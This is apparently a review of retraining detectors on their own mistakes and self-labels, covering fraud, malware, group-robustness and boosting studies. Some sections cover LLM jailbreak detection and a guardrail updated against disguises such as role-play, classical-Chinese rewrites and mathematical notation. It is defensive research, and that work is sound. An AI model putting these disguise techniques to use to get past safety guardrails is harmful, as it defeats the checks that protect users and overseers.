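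A short start and infrequent retraining both make it more likely that a new type begins below 50%. The length of the start matters because the first version's mistakes become training data for all the later ones. When retraining is infrequent, each version labels prompts that have drifted further from the ones it learned from.

The result for uncertain prompts is the most relevant to error-driven retraining. The researchers expected these prompts to be the most useful because they were the most likely to reflect drift, but the detector is also most likely to mislabel them. Training on all the prompts dilutes those wrong labels with many easy, correct ones, while selecting for uncertainty concentrates the wrong labels, much as collecting apparent misses concentrates wrong human labels. Uncertainty sampling makes sense when a person, rather than the classifier, provides the label.

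### Attacks unlike any in the training data

Piet and colleagues also tested the self-trained detector on two kinds of automatically generated attack that didn't appear in their dataset. It caught 10% of the successful attacks of one kind and 14% of the other.

The researchers had expected this kind of problem and built a second system, called active monitoring, that doesn't rely on how a prompt looks. When a prompt leads to a harmful answer, the monitor separates the reusable part of the prompt from the specific request. It then combines the reusable part with ten other harmful requests, each from a different category, and sends them to a language model. If the answers cover at least five categories of harm, the monitor flags the original prompt. It needs no training, and its performance didn't decline over the ten months.

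| | Self-trained detector | Active monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| First unseen kind, successful attacks | 10% | 51% |
| Second unseen kind, successful attacks | 14% | 79% |
| First unseen kind, all attempts | 9% | 40% |
| Second unseen kind, all attempts | 12% | 59% |

The monitor was weaker than the self-trained detector on the ordinary jailbreaks. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 95.9% of those that produced harmful answers and 81.5% of all attempts. But it caught three quarters of the successful jailbreaks that the self-trained detector missed.

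The researchers didn't add the unseen attacks to the weekly stream, so they didn't measure how further self-training would affect them. Recall on these attacks was 10–14%, so by the majority calculation, most would enter the training set labeled as harmless and recall would then fall to zero. The monitor could prevent this because its evidence doesn't come from the classifier's output. Its false-alarm rate is probably too high to label training data automatically, as the researchers acknowledge, so they suggest using it to flag possible new attacks for analysts. At the same rate, the hypothetical detector would produce about 10,000 false alarms a day to check.

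A fraud team usually can't test what a payment does this way. The nearest equivalent is a cardholder dispute, which comes later but is equally independent of the score.

### Self-poisoning in malware detectors

Malware researchers tried self-training earlier, but their first success didn't last. *DroidEvolver* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2019) described a detector for malicious Android apps that updated itself using labels it had assigned. Initially trained on 6,286 apps from 2011, it reached an F1 score of 95.27%, which fell by an average of only 1.06% a year over the next five years.

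Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection*, repeated the evaluation after removing several sources of experimental bias. This time the detector's performance fell rapidly, because it trained on its own wrong labels and then produced more of them, a process the researchers called self-poisoning.

One of the biases was an unrealistically high share of malware, about half of the apps in the original study. As with the jailbreaks, a self-training method can look stable in such a test but fail in real use, where malware is much rarer and false alarms make up more of the "malware" labels.

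Kan and colleagues proposed a sturdier version, DroidEvolver++, and still considered self-labels promising if used with great care. Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025), in *ADAPT*, later tested that version against their own method on five collections of files. In each cell of this table, the first figure is recall and the second is the false-alarm rate:

| Test files | No retraining | DroidEvolver++ | ADAPT | Retraining on true labels |
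|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android apps, 2020–21 | 34% / 0.7% | 53% / 7.8% | 43% / 0.2% | 59% / 0.5% |
| Android apps, 2013–18 | 57% / 1.0% | 34% / 0.3% | 78% / 2.3% | 82% / 0.7% |
| Windows programs, 2020 | 99% / 0.3% | 98% / 15.1% | 99% / 0.2% | 99% / 0.2% |
| Windows programs, 2018 | 89% / 3.6% | 77% / 24.9% | 91% / 4.5% | 90% / 3.5% |
| PDF files, 2012 | 97% / 0.1% | 99.7% / 19.3% | 98% / 0.1% | 99% / 0.1% |

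DroidEvolver++ missed about two thirds of the malware in the older Android collection and flagged 15% to 25% of the harmless files in the last three collections. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because DroidEvolver++ combines simple linear models, while the results in the other columns come from XGBoost, a more powerful method based on decision trees.

ADAPT's main change is to use a separate confidence threshold for each label. For the older Android apps, the best thresholds for XGBoost were 0.97 for "harmless" and 0.70 for "malware". Alam and colleagues reason that malware authors try to make their programs look harmless, but makers of harmless apps have no reason to make theirs look malicious. A confident "harmless" label is therefore less trustworthy than it seems, and an app labeled "malware" with low confidence may be disguised malware worth learning from. Separate thresholds also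 help with the imbalance described earlier, in which a rare event needs a very high score to get the right label.

Each label's threshold moves toward the classifier's average confidence among files given that label. The new threshold is λμ + (1 − λ)τ, where τ is the old threshold, μ is that average, and λ sets the speed of adjustment. ADAPT also trains on blends of two files and their labels, which makes the classifier less overconfident. Replacing the separate thresholds with a single high one lowered recall over the first six months from 73% to 69% with one type of model, from 79% to 75% with another, and by less than a percentage point with XGBoost.

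The lower threshold for "malware" let more and more harmless apps into the training data as malware, especially after the fourth year. This explains why XGBoost's false-alarm rate rose from 1.0% to 2.3% on the older Android apps. The method also needed more human labels than its description suggests, because for most collections the researchers used a separate set of labelled files to choose the thresholds and other settings from 200 combinations.

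### Results by malware family

Malware families, groups of programs with a common origin, are the closest equivalent to event types in these studies. Few of the results cover rare families.

Alam and colleagues tested family classification on the ten most common families in each Windows collection, plus harmless programs. They averaged F1 across the categories, so a small family counted as much as a large one. ADAPT raised this average from 62.4 to 65.2 in the 2018 collection and from 71.0 to 71.4 in the 2020 one. The three other self-training methods they tried scored below a classifier that was never retrained. The average could rise even if the classifier stopped recognizing one family, and the test excluded the less common families, which are most at risk of this.

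When tested on malware families it had never seen, the 2018 classifier mistook between 6.6% and 9.8% of the files for harmless ones. This low rate is only weak reassurance, because harmless programs made up only about 9% of the original training set, so the classifier was unlikely to label unfamiliar files "harmless" by default. The paper doesn't report the same figure for a classifier without self-training.

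Li and Bertino (2025), in *LFreeDA*, produced self-labels more cautiously. Each month they trained a new labelling model on the old labelled files and the new unlabelled ones together, so that it would learn features common to both, rather than using last month's classifier. They kept a self-label only if the model was at least 95% confident and the file wasn't an outlier among files with the same label. On Windows malware from 2024, this filter kept 61% of the files and raised label accuracy from 79.8% to 88.2%. The final classifier was 82% accurate on average, between 7.6 and 12.6 points above classifiers without adaptation and at most 4 points below those trained on true labels.

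The outlier rule has mixed effects on rare types. If the model confidently labels an unusual attack "harmless", the rule may keep that mistake out of the training set. But the rule may also remove a correctly labelled attack because it looks unlike other malware, which would prevent the model from learning from that example.

In a separate test on seven malware families, 77% of the self-labels that passed both filters were correct, but accuracy varied greatly between families. Li and Bertino recommend a rough minimum of 244 unlabelled files per category, because categories with at least that many did noticeably better. There is very little evidence for this minimum, since only two categories in the test were large enough, and one of them was harmless programs. If the minimum is right, type B would reach 244 events in under two weeks, and type C would take about 20 years.

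### Adding a few human labels

A small number of human labels seems to do more good than a large number of self-labels. Alam and colleagues tried having people label the 50 most uncertain apps each month:

| F1 with XGBoost | Android apps, 2020–21 | Android apps, 2013–18 |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 44.9 | 66.5 |
| Self-labels only (ADAPT) | 57.1 | 73.2 |
| 50 human labels a month, no self-labels | 81.3 | 88.7 |
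| 50 human labels a month and self-labels | 81.7 | 89.4 |

Once people were labelling 50 apps a month, self-labels added less than a point. On the older apps, self-labels still raised recall from 84% to 90%, but they also more than doubled the false-alarm rate, from 0.36% to 0.79%. Uncertain cases did a lot of harm in the jailbreak experiment, where the model labelled them, but they were very valuable here because people labelled them.

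*CITADEL* (Haque, Kamol and colleagues, 2025) also combines human labels with self-labels, using between 50 and 400 human labels a month. For human labelling, it picks apps that are close to the decision boundary, unlike any labelled app, or hard to classify with confidence. For the other apps, it keeps self-labels with at least 95% confidence. The classifier produces each self-label from a slightly altered version of the app's features, then is trained to give the same answer after a larger alteration. This is meant to stop it from relying on a few features that malware authors may change.

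On a collection of Android apps from 2013 to 2025, recall was 66% with 50 human labels a month and 76% with 400. A version trained only once had recall of 25%, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the human labels from that of retraining. The choice of apps to label also matters a lot. When 400 apps a month were chosen at random for labeling, recall was only 33%.

Haque and colleagues don't report recall by family, but they do count the malware samples that appear only once in their data, which they found hard to classify. In 2020, these made up 24,791 of the 46,355 malicious apps in the collection. Some may reflect labelling problems rather than unique malware. If most are unique, though, rare types make up about half of that year's malware, and a method that learns from groups of similar apps can do little to help classify them.

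### When wrong labels accumulate and when they cancel out

An earlier theorem about gradual change, which Alam and colleagues rely on, can explain why self-training helped in some of these studies and hurt in others. It assumes that each batch differs only slightly from the one before, that the share of events stays the same, and that a good classifier can separate the two categories with some margin. Under those conditions, self-training can adapt the classifier to the data even after they have changed so much that the original classifier would get most cases wrong. The jailbreak data seem to have come close to meeting the theorem's assumptions. But the theorem doesn't cover a fraud scheme unlike any before it, because the change from earlier fraud isn't small.

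*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) analyses a system in which people supply some of each round's new labels and the model supplies the rest. Suppose that training shifts the rate at which the model gives a certain answer by at most δ from that answer's rate in the training labels. The model's labels carry some of that shift into the next round's training data, and training can then add another δ. If people supply m new labels per round and the model supplies k, the total shift can't exceed δ(m + k)/m. This limit is 2δ if people supply half the new labels and 10δ if they supply a tenth, but there is no limit from the formula if they supply none.

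Every type A case is an event, and the detector flags 95% of them, so δ is 5 points. If people supply half of the new labels, recall can fall short of 100% by at most 2δ, so it stays at or above 90%. For type B, δ is 80 points and 2δ is 160, so the bound doesn't rule out recall of zero. The guarantee is useful only for types that the classifier already handles well.

Taori and Hashimoto also found that a system is more stable when the model's outputs behave like random samples from its training data. The majority rule prevents this by turning a 20% share of "event" labels into none. If the team instead drew each self-label at random, using the estimated 20% probability of "event", about four of the 20 type B events a day would still get the right label. This would stop the collapse but leave the other 16 mislabeled.

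Learning the majority label can also be useful when some labels are wrong. *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (Das, Dhillon and colleagues, 2024) proves that when a simple kind of classifier is trained on labels that include random errors, retraining it on its own predictions can improve its accuracy. For example, suppose a team has 100 stored type B events, and clerical errors have changed 30 of the labels to "harmless". A classifier that learns the majority label will label all 100 events as type B, so its predictions are more accurate than the labels it learned from.

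This works for a small type as well as a large one, as long as most of its labels are right and the errors are random. But a detector's misses are systematic. The 16 missed type B events all have wrong labels because the detector doesn't recognise their type.

Das and colleagues also tested a version that retrains only on cases where the prediction agrees with the given label. In an image experiment with deliberately noisy labels, this raised accuracy by more than six points. This is nearly the opposite of error-driven retraining, which selects cases where the two disagree. If a team had correct labels for all 20 of a day's type B events, keeping only the agreements would discard the 16 that the classifier missed. The method is therefore suitable when the labels are less reliable than the classifier, but not when a person has carefully checked the cases the classifier missed.

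### When self-labels are safe for a rare type

Before letting the current detector label its own training data, a team can measure its recall on stored events of each type. Recall for a type should be well above 50%, because harmless cases that resemble it also count towards the majority. Type A easily meets this requirement, but type B does not. If the team has only a few stored events of a type, the estimate will be too rough to rely on.

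The team can still use self-training when it fails for one type of event, such as type B. It can keep unflagged cases that resemble known type B events out of the training set, treating them as unlabelled instead of harmless. Leaving them out has little effect, because the detector has far more harmless cases than it needs. If the team set aside the 10,000 unflagged cases most similar to type B, it would still have 989,000 others from the same day.

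The team can also add fewer self-labeled "harmless" cases to the training data. In the card-fraud experiment described earlier, Carcillo and colleagues added only 1,000 random unchecked payments a day, labeled as genuine. Over 62 days, the hypothetical team's analysts confirm 248 type B events. Adding every unflagged case as harmless would mislabel 992 missed type B events, four times the number confirmed. With 1,000 random unflagged cases a day, only about one of them would be added. The smaller sample also contains fewer harmless cases that look like type B, so false alarms may increase.

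The original human labels should stay in the training set. When Alam and colleagues removed them and continued with self-labels alone, ADAPT helped at first, but its average F1 over the whole test on the older Android apps was 61.2, lower than the 66.5 of a classifier that was never retrained. The decline may come partly from forgetting and partly from losing the only labels the classifier hadn't produced itself. New human labels are also needed, preferably for uncertain cases and a random sample of confident ones, since a confidence threshold won't filter out confident mistakes.

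The team can't establish that self-labels are safe for type C, because about 12 events a year are too few to show whether recall is above or below 50%. Self-training might still help if type C resembles type A. If it doesn't, the next version will train on each missed event as a harmless case, unless a victim's report lets the team correct the label first.

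## Building the training set: mistakes only, mistakes upweighted, or mistakes among everything else

After labelling a classifier's mistakes, a team can retrain it on the mistakes alone, give them extra weight within a larger training set, or add them to the rest of the training data at ordinary weight.

### Mistakes only

Suppose the hypothetical team learns the true label of every case one day and trains the next version on the 850 mistakes alone. The old detector flagged the 825 false alarms, which should be labeled "harmless", and didn't flag the 25 misses, which should be labeled "event". A new version that reverses every old decision therefore gets all 850 right. This is true of any two-label classifier's mistakes, because the correct label is always the one the classifier didn't choose.

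On the full traffic, the reversed detector would flag 999,000 cases a day and catch 25 of the 200 events. Recall would fall from 95% to 5% for type A but rise from 20% to 80% for type B. A team that tested the new version only on the old one's mistakes, or only on type B, would see a large improvement and miss the overall decline.

A classifier trained only on mistakes may not learn to reverse every earlier prediction, but no example in the training set would penalize it for doing so. With one-sided feedback, where all the known mistakes are false alarms, a detector that flags nothing also classifies every training example correctly.

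One way to avoid the reversal is to keep using the old classifier for the cases it handles well. Daoudi, Allix and colleagues (2022), in *A two-steps approach to improve the performance of Android malware detectors*, did this with ten variants of four published detectors. They split the apps into an easy part, which contained only about 5% of each detector's mistakes, and a difficult part, which contained the rest of the mistakes and many apps that the detector had classified correctly. The old detector classified the easy apps, and a second model trained only on difficult apps classified the difficult ones.

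Plain retraining on the difficult apps reduced errors on them for seven of the ten detectors, by up to 42%, but increased errors for the other three, by up to 28%. A more elaborate version improved nine detectors and left the tenth unchanged. It first trained four networks on different pairings of the old detector's correct and incorrect verdicts. One of the four was trained only on mistakes, but the final model combined its output with the other three networks' outputs.

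Dividing the work like this risks missing events of a rare type. If the hypothetical detector ranks a type B event 600,000th out of a million, the event looks like an easy harmless case and would never reach the second model.

### What extra weight does to the scores

Upweighting makes each selected case count λ times in training. If a classifier that outputs probabilities can't tell a group of cases apart, ordinary training teaches it to give each of them a score of η, the share of the group that are events.

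If the old version did not flag the group, its mistakes there are the events. Counting each of them λ times gives the events a total weight of λη and the harmless cases a total weight of 1 − η, so the new version learns a score of λη/(λη + 1 − η). If the old version flagged the group, its mistakes are the harmless cases, and the new version learns a score of η/(η + λ(1 − η)).

The effect is easier to see in odds, the ratio of events to harmless cases. Upweighting multiplies the odds by λ in unflagged groups and divides them by λ in flagged ones. An unflagged group therefore overtakes a flagged one if its original odds were more than 1/λ² times the flagged group's, or 1/25 when λ is 5. As λ grows, more unflagged groups overtake flagged ones, until every unflagged group ranks above every flagged one.

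Suppose the hypothetical team flags every case that scores at least 5%, and the 16 missed type B events belong to a group of 800 cases, of which the other 784 are harmless. Events make up 2% of that group, so the detector doesn't flag it. With λ at 5, the group's score rises to 9.3%. The score of the 1,000 cases originally flagged, treated as one group, falls from 17.5% to 4.1%. The retrained detector flags the 800 cases and no longer flags the 1,000, so recall rises from 20% to 80% for type B and falls from 95% to zero for type A.

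With one-sided feedback, the team has no known misses to upweight, but upweighting the false alarms still lowers the predicted event probability for flagged cases to 4.1%. That is below the 5% threshold, so the detector stops raising alarms. If the flagged cases vary in how suspicious they are, only those with a real event probability above about 21% will still set off an alarm, and these are unlikely to include the few type B events that the detector catches.

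Because the team chose λ, it can reverse this shift exactly. A learned score of 4.1% corresponds to odds of 0.042. Multiplying by λ, here 5, gives odds of 0.212, or a probability of 17.5%. In general, a learned score q in a flagged region becomes λq/(λq + 1 − q). In an unflagged region where the team upweighted the misses, it divides the odds by λ instead. The team therefore needs to keep the old version to know which correction applies to each case.

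Lowering the threshold is a poor substitute for upweighting. The equivalent threshold for previously flagged cases would be about 1%, but the detector would then also flag previously unflagged cases that score between 1% and 5%, which the upweighting did not affect.

Upweighting is useful because real classifiers have limited data, capacity and training time, and may otherwise learn very little about a small group. With unlimited data and a classifier flexible enough to learn every group separately, upweighting followed by the correction would give the same scores as ordinary training.

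Upweighting also amplifies wrong labels. If 0.1% of harmless cases are labelled "event", as in the earlier labelling example, the learned score for an ordinary harmless case rises from 0.1% to 0.5% when λ is 5. Once λ exceeds about 53, the wrong labels alone raise that score above 5%, and the detector flags nearly everything.

### Boosting: half the weight on the last mistakes

AdaBoost, a boosting algorithm Freund and Schapire introduced in 1995, sets λ automatically. Every training case starts with the same weight. In each round, the algorithm trains a simple classifier and measures ε, the share of the total weight on cases the classifier gets wrong. It multiplies the weights of those cases by √((1 − ε)/ε), divides the other weights by the same amount, and rescales all the weights to add up to one.

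Before rescaling, the misclassified cases have a total weight of ε × √((1 − ε)/ε) = √(ε(1 − ε)), and the correctly classified cases have the same total. The last round's mistakes therefore always carry exactly half the weight in the next round. On the new weights, the last classifier does no better than chance, so the next one has to learn something different to be useful.

For the hypothetical detector, ε is 0.00085, so each mistake counts as much as about 1,175 correctly classified cases. By the formulas above, the score of the flagged cases would fall to 0.02%, and the average score of the unflagged cases would rise to 2.9%. A new version trained with these weights alone would nearly reverse the old one.

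AdaBoost avoids this because its final answer is a weighted vote of all the classifiers. Each classifier's vote has a weight of ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε), where ε is its weighted error rate. The hypothetical detector's vote has a weight of 3.5, while a second classifier with a weighted error rate of 30% would have a weight of 0.4. A team that copies AdaBoost's reweighting of the training cases but replaces the old detector loses this protection.

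Hard example mining in image detection avoids the reversal in other ways. Sung and Poggio added their detector's false alarms to a training set that still contained all the faces. A later method selects the hardest examples again at every step. If the network began to reverse its decisions, it would get the formerly easy examples wrong, and training on those would correct it.

When some labels are wrong, much of the extra weight goes to the mislabelled cases. In a character-recognition task, Freund and Schapire found that the images with the highest weights were often mislabelled or ambiguous. They considered this useful for finding bad labels, but warned that many such cases hurt performance. *Robust and Efficient Boosting Method using the Conditional Risk* (2018) tracks the weights from round to round. In AdaBoost, the average weight of mislabelled cases rises rapidly and stays well above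 its level in a modified version that treats some labels as less reliable than others from the start.

Long and Servedio (2008), in *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters*, proved that adjusting the weighting formula can't fully solve the problem of label errors. For any nonzero rate of random label errors, they constructed a dataset that AdaBoost and a broad family of similar algorithms learn perfectly from clean labels but get half wrong when trained with the errors.

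The dataset has four cases, two of them identical, and all belong to the same class. One case lies far from the correct boundary. When some copies of it are mislabeled, the correct boundary incurs a very large penalty for them, so the algorithm tilts its boundary to reduce the penalty. Another case determines the direction of the tilt, and the tilted boundary puts the identical pair on the wrong side. Long and Servedio (2010), a journal version with the same title, added that stopping the training early doesn't help.

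In *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023) traced the failure to the kind of model used in the proof, which can draw only straight boundaries, rather than to the weighting or the algorithm. The theorem is therefore less of a concern for detectors built from decision trees or neural networks, although in practice weight still piles up on wrong labels.

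*A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) suggests reducing the weight of cases far from the boundary, whatever their label, once the classifier is roughly right. The paper presents some evidence that this limits the damage from wrong labels. But the algorithm can't distinguish a type B event that the detector confidently scores as harmless from a harmless case with the wrong label, so it would reduce the weight of both.

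### Just Train Twice

In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) used a single round of upweighting to help neglected groups. They trained a model for a limited time, so that it still misclassified some of its training examples. They then trained a second model on the whole training set, counting each misclassified example λ times.

The researchers tested this on four datasets in which an unreliable clue usually gives the right answer. In Waterbirds, a model distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, and ordinary models often get such images wrong. In CelebA, the model predicts whether a celebrity is blond, and the corresponding group is blond men. The task in CivilComments is to identify toxic online comments, and the task in MultiNLI is to determine how two sentences are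 logically related.

In each cell, the first figure is accuracy on the group where the method does worst, and the second is average accuracy:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Training with every example's group known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% / 97.3% | 86.7% / 93.3% | 91.4% / 93.5% |
| CelebA | 47.2% / 95.6% | 81.1% / 88.0% | 88.9% / 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% / 82.4% | 72.6% / 78.6% | 77.7% / 81.4% |
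| CivilComments | 57.4% / 92.6% | 69.3% / 91.1% | 69.9% / 88.9% |

Worst-group accuracy rose by about 16 points on average, three quarters of the improvement that full group information would have given. Average accuracy fell by about four points. That is a reasonable loss for sorting photographs, but for the hypothetical detector it would mean around 40,000 extra errors a day, nearly all of them false alarms.

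Neglected groups were overrepresented among the mistakes. Waterbirds on land made up 1.2% of the training images but 19% of the mistakes, and the collected mistakes included 87.5% of that group. In MultiNLI, the worst group made up 1.0% of the training examples and only 2.2% of the mistakes, and the benefit was smaller.

When Liu and colleagues replaced each mistake with a random example from the same group, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell by less than a percentage point, to 86.0%. The mistakes were useful mainly as a sign of which groups needed more weight. A team that already knows which events are type B can therefore upweight all of them, including the ones the detector caught.

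In the same study, updating the list of mistakes every 10 or 20 passes through the data during the second training run reduced worst-group accuracy to 77.1% and 72.1%, while updating it every 30 or 50 passes gave 86.8% and 88.6%. A related method that constantly shifts weight to the examples with the largest errors kept switching between groups, and at times upweighted as little as 20% of the worst group. A daily retraining loop could switch in a similar way. If extra weight on missed type B events fixes the problem, few type B events will appear among the next day's mistakes, so type B will lose its extra weight and its recall may fall again.

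The method doesn't need group labels for training, but it does need them for choosing λ and deciding when to stop. When Liu and colleagues chose these settings to maximise average accuracy, worst-group accuracy was only 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, both lower than ordinary training achieved with well-chosen settings. However, a small labelled set was enough to choose better settings. With 119 labelled images on Waterbirds, about 13 of which would have been waterbirds on land, worst-group accuracy was 86.9%.

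The worst groups in these tests made up about 1% of the training data, which is roughly 500 times type B's share of the hypothetical traffic. The researchers also knew about all the misses, while a team with one-sided feedback would not.

### When upweighting backfires

Giving a small group more weight doesn't add new examples of it. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of upweighting a rare class, or sampling it more often, until it counts as much as the common one. On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy collapsed during long training runs and ended up no better than without balancing.

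LaBonte and colleagues believe that the models overfitted to the small group inside the rare class. CelebA has 1,387 images of blond men among 162,770 training images, and balancing the classes means a model trains on each of them nearly six times as often. The model can then memorise those men instead of learning to recognise blond men in general. Stopping the training at the right time seemed to prevent the collapse in accuracy. Just Train Twice carries the same risk, but these results don't show how often it fails in this way, because LaBonte and colleagues weighted whole classes instead of mistakes and trained for longer than usual.

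The alternative is to discard examples from the common class until the two classes are the same size. This worked best on CelebA, where the common class has no very small group, but it hurt performance on Waterbirds. Landbirds are the common class in Waterbirds, and few of them appear on water, so discarding two thirds of the landbirds left very few on water.

Combining the two approaches worked best on Waterbirds and CivilComments. The researchers discarded common examples until the ratio was two or three to one, then sampled the classes equally often. Fully balancing the hypothetical detector's classes would make each event count 5,000 times. If the team first kept only 10,000 randomly chosen harmless cases a day, each event would need to count 50 times. That is still far more than in these experiments, where the most unequal dataset had a ratio of about eight to one. The risk of overfitting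 to a handful of type B events would therefore be considerable.

The worst mistakes aren't always the best cases to learn from either. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, took fully trained networks and adjusted only the last layer, which turns the features that a network has learned into a decision. They did this with a small set of cases held back from training, chosen in one of three ways. Worst-group accuracy was as follows:

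| Cases used for the adjustment | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 91.1% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 65.0% |
| Those the network got most wrong | 92.6% | 83.0% | 62.7% | 72.2% |
| Those on which it disagreed most with a less-trained copy | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

Training on mistakes worked better than training on random cases on three datasets, though only the gain on MultiNLI clearly exceeds the variation between runs. On CivilComments, it worked much worse. The researchers suggest that selecting by error picks the most difficult or mislabelled cases, while selecting by disagreement picks uncertain ones.

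Some networks couldn't learn the mistakes at all. On MultiNLI, accuracy on the cases used for the adjustment was as low as 0%, which suggests that the existing features lacked the information needed to classify them correctly. A fraud team that retrains only the last layer to save time could have the same problem with a type of fraud that its features don't capture, however much weight it gives the missed cases.

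A group can benefit without equal representation. When LaBonte and colleagues varied the amount of worst-group data while keeping the classes balanced, the first quarter of the data produced, on average, two thirds of the improvement. On CelebA, that meant 23 blond men alongside 161 blond women. Some of the gain came from balancing the classes, but the result is encouraging for a team with few examples of a rare type.

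### Removing outliers from the mistakes

In *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities*, Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022) added a cleaning step to Just Train Twice because collected mistakes often include wrong labels. They measured how far each example lay from the centre of its labelled class in the network's learned features, and gave no extra weight to mistakes that were unusually far away. They tested this on MultiNLI and on FEVER, a dataset for judging whether a piece of evidence supports a claim.

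| | FEVER, worst group | FEVER, average | MultiNLI, worst group | MultiNLI, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 48.6% | 87.8% | 72.0% | 84.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 50.5% | 86.8% | 75.5% | 83.0% |
| Just Train Twice without outliers | 50.2% | 87.4% | 77.3% | 83.0% |

The cleaning helped the worst group on MultiNLI and average accuracy on FEVER, but it did not help FEVER's worst group. In samples of 100 from FEVER, the researchers found 24 wrong labels among the outliers and one among the other examples. On MultiNLI, they found 10 among the outliers and four among the others.

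The method is therefore good at finding suspicious labels, but most of the outliers were correctly labelled. Nearly all of them came from a single class in each dataset, so the cleaning affected some classes far more than others. Like the outlier rule for malware described earlier, it could also remove correctly labelled type C events. Having a person check the outliers would take more work than discarding them automatically, but it would keep the rare events. Chen and colleagues removed about 2,000 examples from each set of mistakes, which is few enough to check by hand.

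### A guardrail retrained six times

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds training sets around a commercial classifier's mistakes. The classifier is a guardrail, a small language model that labels chatbot requests and answers as harmful or harmless. Sangfor, a Chinese security company where some of the researchers work, sells the guardrail. Since April 2026, the company has updated it mainly through a set of AI agents called SESG.

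A round begins when the guardrail lets through something new. Staff learn of new jailbreak techniques from customers, internal tests, research papers and security forums. Customers also report most new kinds of harmful content. The system also looks for conversations whose meaning is far from anything in the training data, groups similar ones, and alerts staff to any group of at least 30. If staff confirm a threat, they write a description of it and supply at least 30 examples.

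The first agent then generates about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new jailbreak technique, it rewrites stored requests in the new style and keeps their labels. For a new kind of content, it imitates the examples and also writes harmless requests on the same subject. The gambling set, for instance, includes requests for material that discourages gambling, so that the guardrail doesn't learn to block every mention of gambling.

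A second agent checks the labels against the staff's description and selects examples by difficulty. It runs the current guardrail on each example eight times. An example is "hard" if the guardrail gets it wrong even once or has an average confidence of 80% or less, so some hard examples are ones the guardrail got right with low confidence. The agent keeps all the hard examples and some easy ones. For the label that the guardrail handles better, it keeps half as many easy examples as hard ones. For the other label, it keeps a quarter as many easy examples as hard ones.

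A third agent trains a new guardrail from the original language model on all the examples kept from this and earlier rounds. If F1 on the new threat is below 90, the system generates more examples. If it is at least 95 and no earlier threat's score has dropped by more than five points, the system deploys the new version. Otherwise, it tries corrective reinforcement learning that penalises misses more than false alarms. Staff take over after a second failure.

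Ming and colleagues report F1 for six rounds between April and June 2026, using test sets drawn mainly from real traffic:

| Round | New threat | Before the round | After the round | After round six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| 2 | False claims about which country owns a territory | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| 3 | Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
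| 4 | Help with gambling | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| 5 | Role-play that disguises a harmful request | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| 6 | Requests disguised as mathematical notation | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

Each round fixed the weakness that prompted it, and later rounds barely reduced the earlier gains. From the original guardrail to the sixth update, scores rose on five of six general safety tests and fell by 0.2 points on the other. Each round took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. Over the two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on attacks in a language with little training data, because the models that generate the examples were also weak in that language. Rare languages may therefore be hard for both the guardrail and the system meant to repair it.

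To test the selection rule, the researchers tried different mixes of training data for two threats on which the original guardrail made opposite kinds of mistakes. It missed most of the gambling requests but blocked two thirds of the harmless role-play.

| Threat and training mix | New examples | Recall | False-alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling: original guardrail | None | 42.6% | 17.8% | 52.42 |
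| Gambling: all examples | 4,000 | 96.9% | 2.0% | 97.32 |
| Gambling: hard examples only | 2,080 | 89.9% | 8.8% | 90.06 |
| Gambling: hard, plus more easy ones from the weaker side | 2,980 | 96.6% | 8.0% | 94.00 |
| Gambling: hard, plus more easy ones from the stronger side | 2,740 | 98.9% | 1.5% | 98.61 |
| Role-play: original guardrail | None | 97.4% | 66.9% | 84.12 |
| Role-play: all examples | 4,000 | 97.6% | 1.4% | 98.46 |
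| Role-play: hard examples only | 1,674 | 89.4% | 3.1% | 89.37 |
| Role-play: hard, plus more easy ones from the weaker side | 2,368 | 95.3% | 1.4% | 97.26 |
| Role-play: hard, plus more easy ones from the stronger side | 2,235 | 97.7% | 1.7% | 98.44 |

Training only on hard examples lowered F1 by seven to nine points compared with training on all examples. F1 fell even though the hard examples included some correct answers and the training set kept examples from earlier rounds, which should both have prevented a full reversal. Wrong self-labels could explain the similar drop that Piet and colleagues saw with uncertain prompts, but here an agent had checked the labels.

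Judging by the set sizes, the mistakes skewed the training data toward harmful examples: about 1,520 of the hard gambling examples were harmful and 560 were harmless, a ratio of 2.7 to one. Adding more easy examples from the weaker side raised the ratio to 3.3, and adding more from the stronger side lowered it to 2.3. The two most lopsided sets produced false-alarm rates of 8% or more. The difference between 2.7 and 2.3 seems too small to explain all of the improvement, so the easy examples probably also helped the guardrail keep recognizing ordinary cases.

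The experiment is much weaker evidence for selecting examples instead of keeping them all. The selected mix beat the full set by 1.3 points on gambling and tied with it on role-play, and the paper gives no margin of error for either comparison. The selected mix's clear advantage is that it used 30% to 45% fewer new examples, so a team with enough computing power could keep the full set.

The false-alarm rates would also be far too high for the hypothetical detector, since 1.5% of its harmless cases is about 15,000 a day. The study reports results by threat, so it doesn't show whether the guardrail stopped catching a rare variant of one threat.

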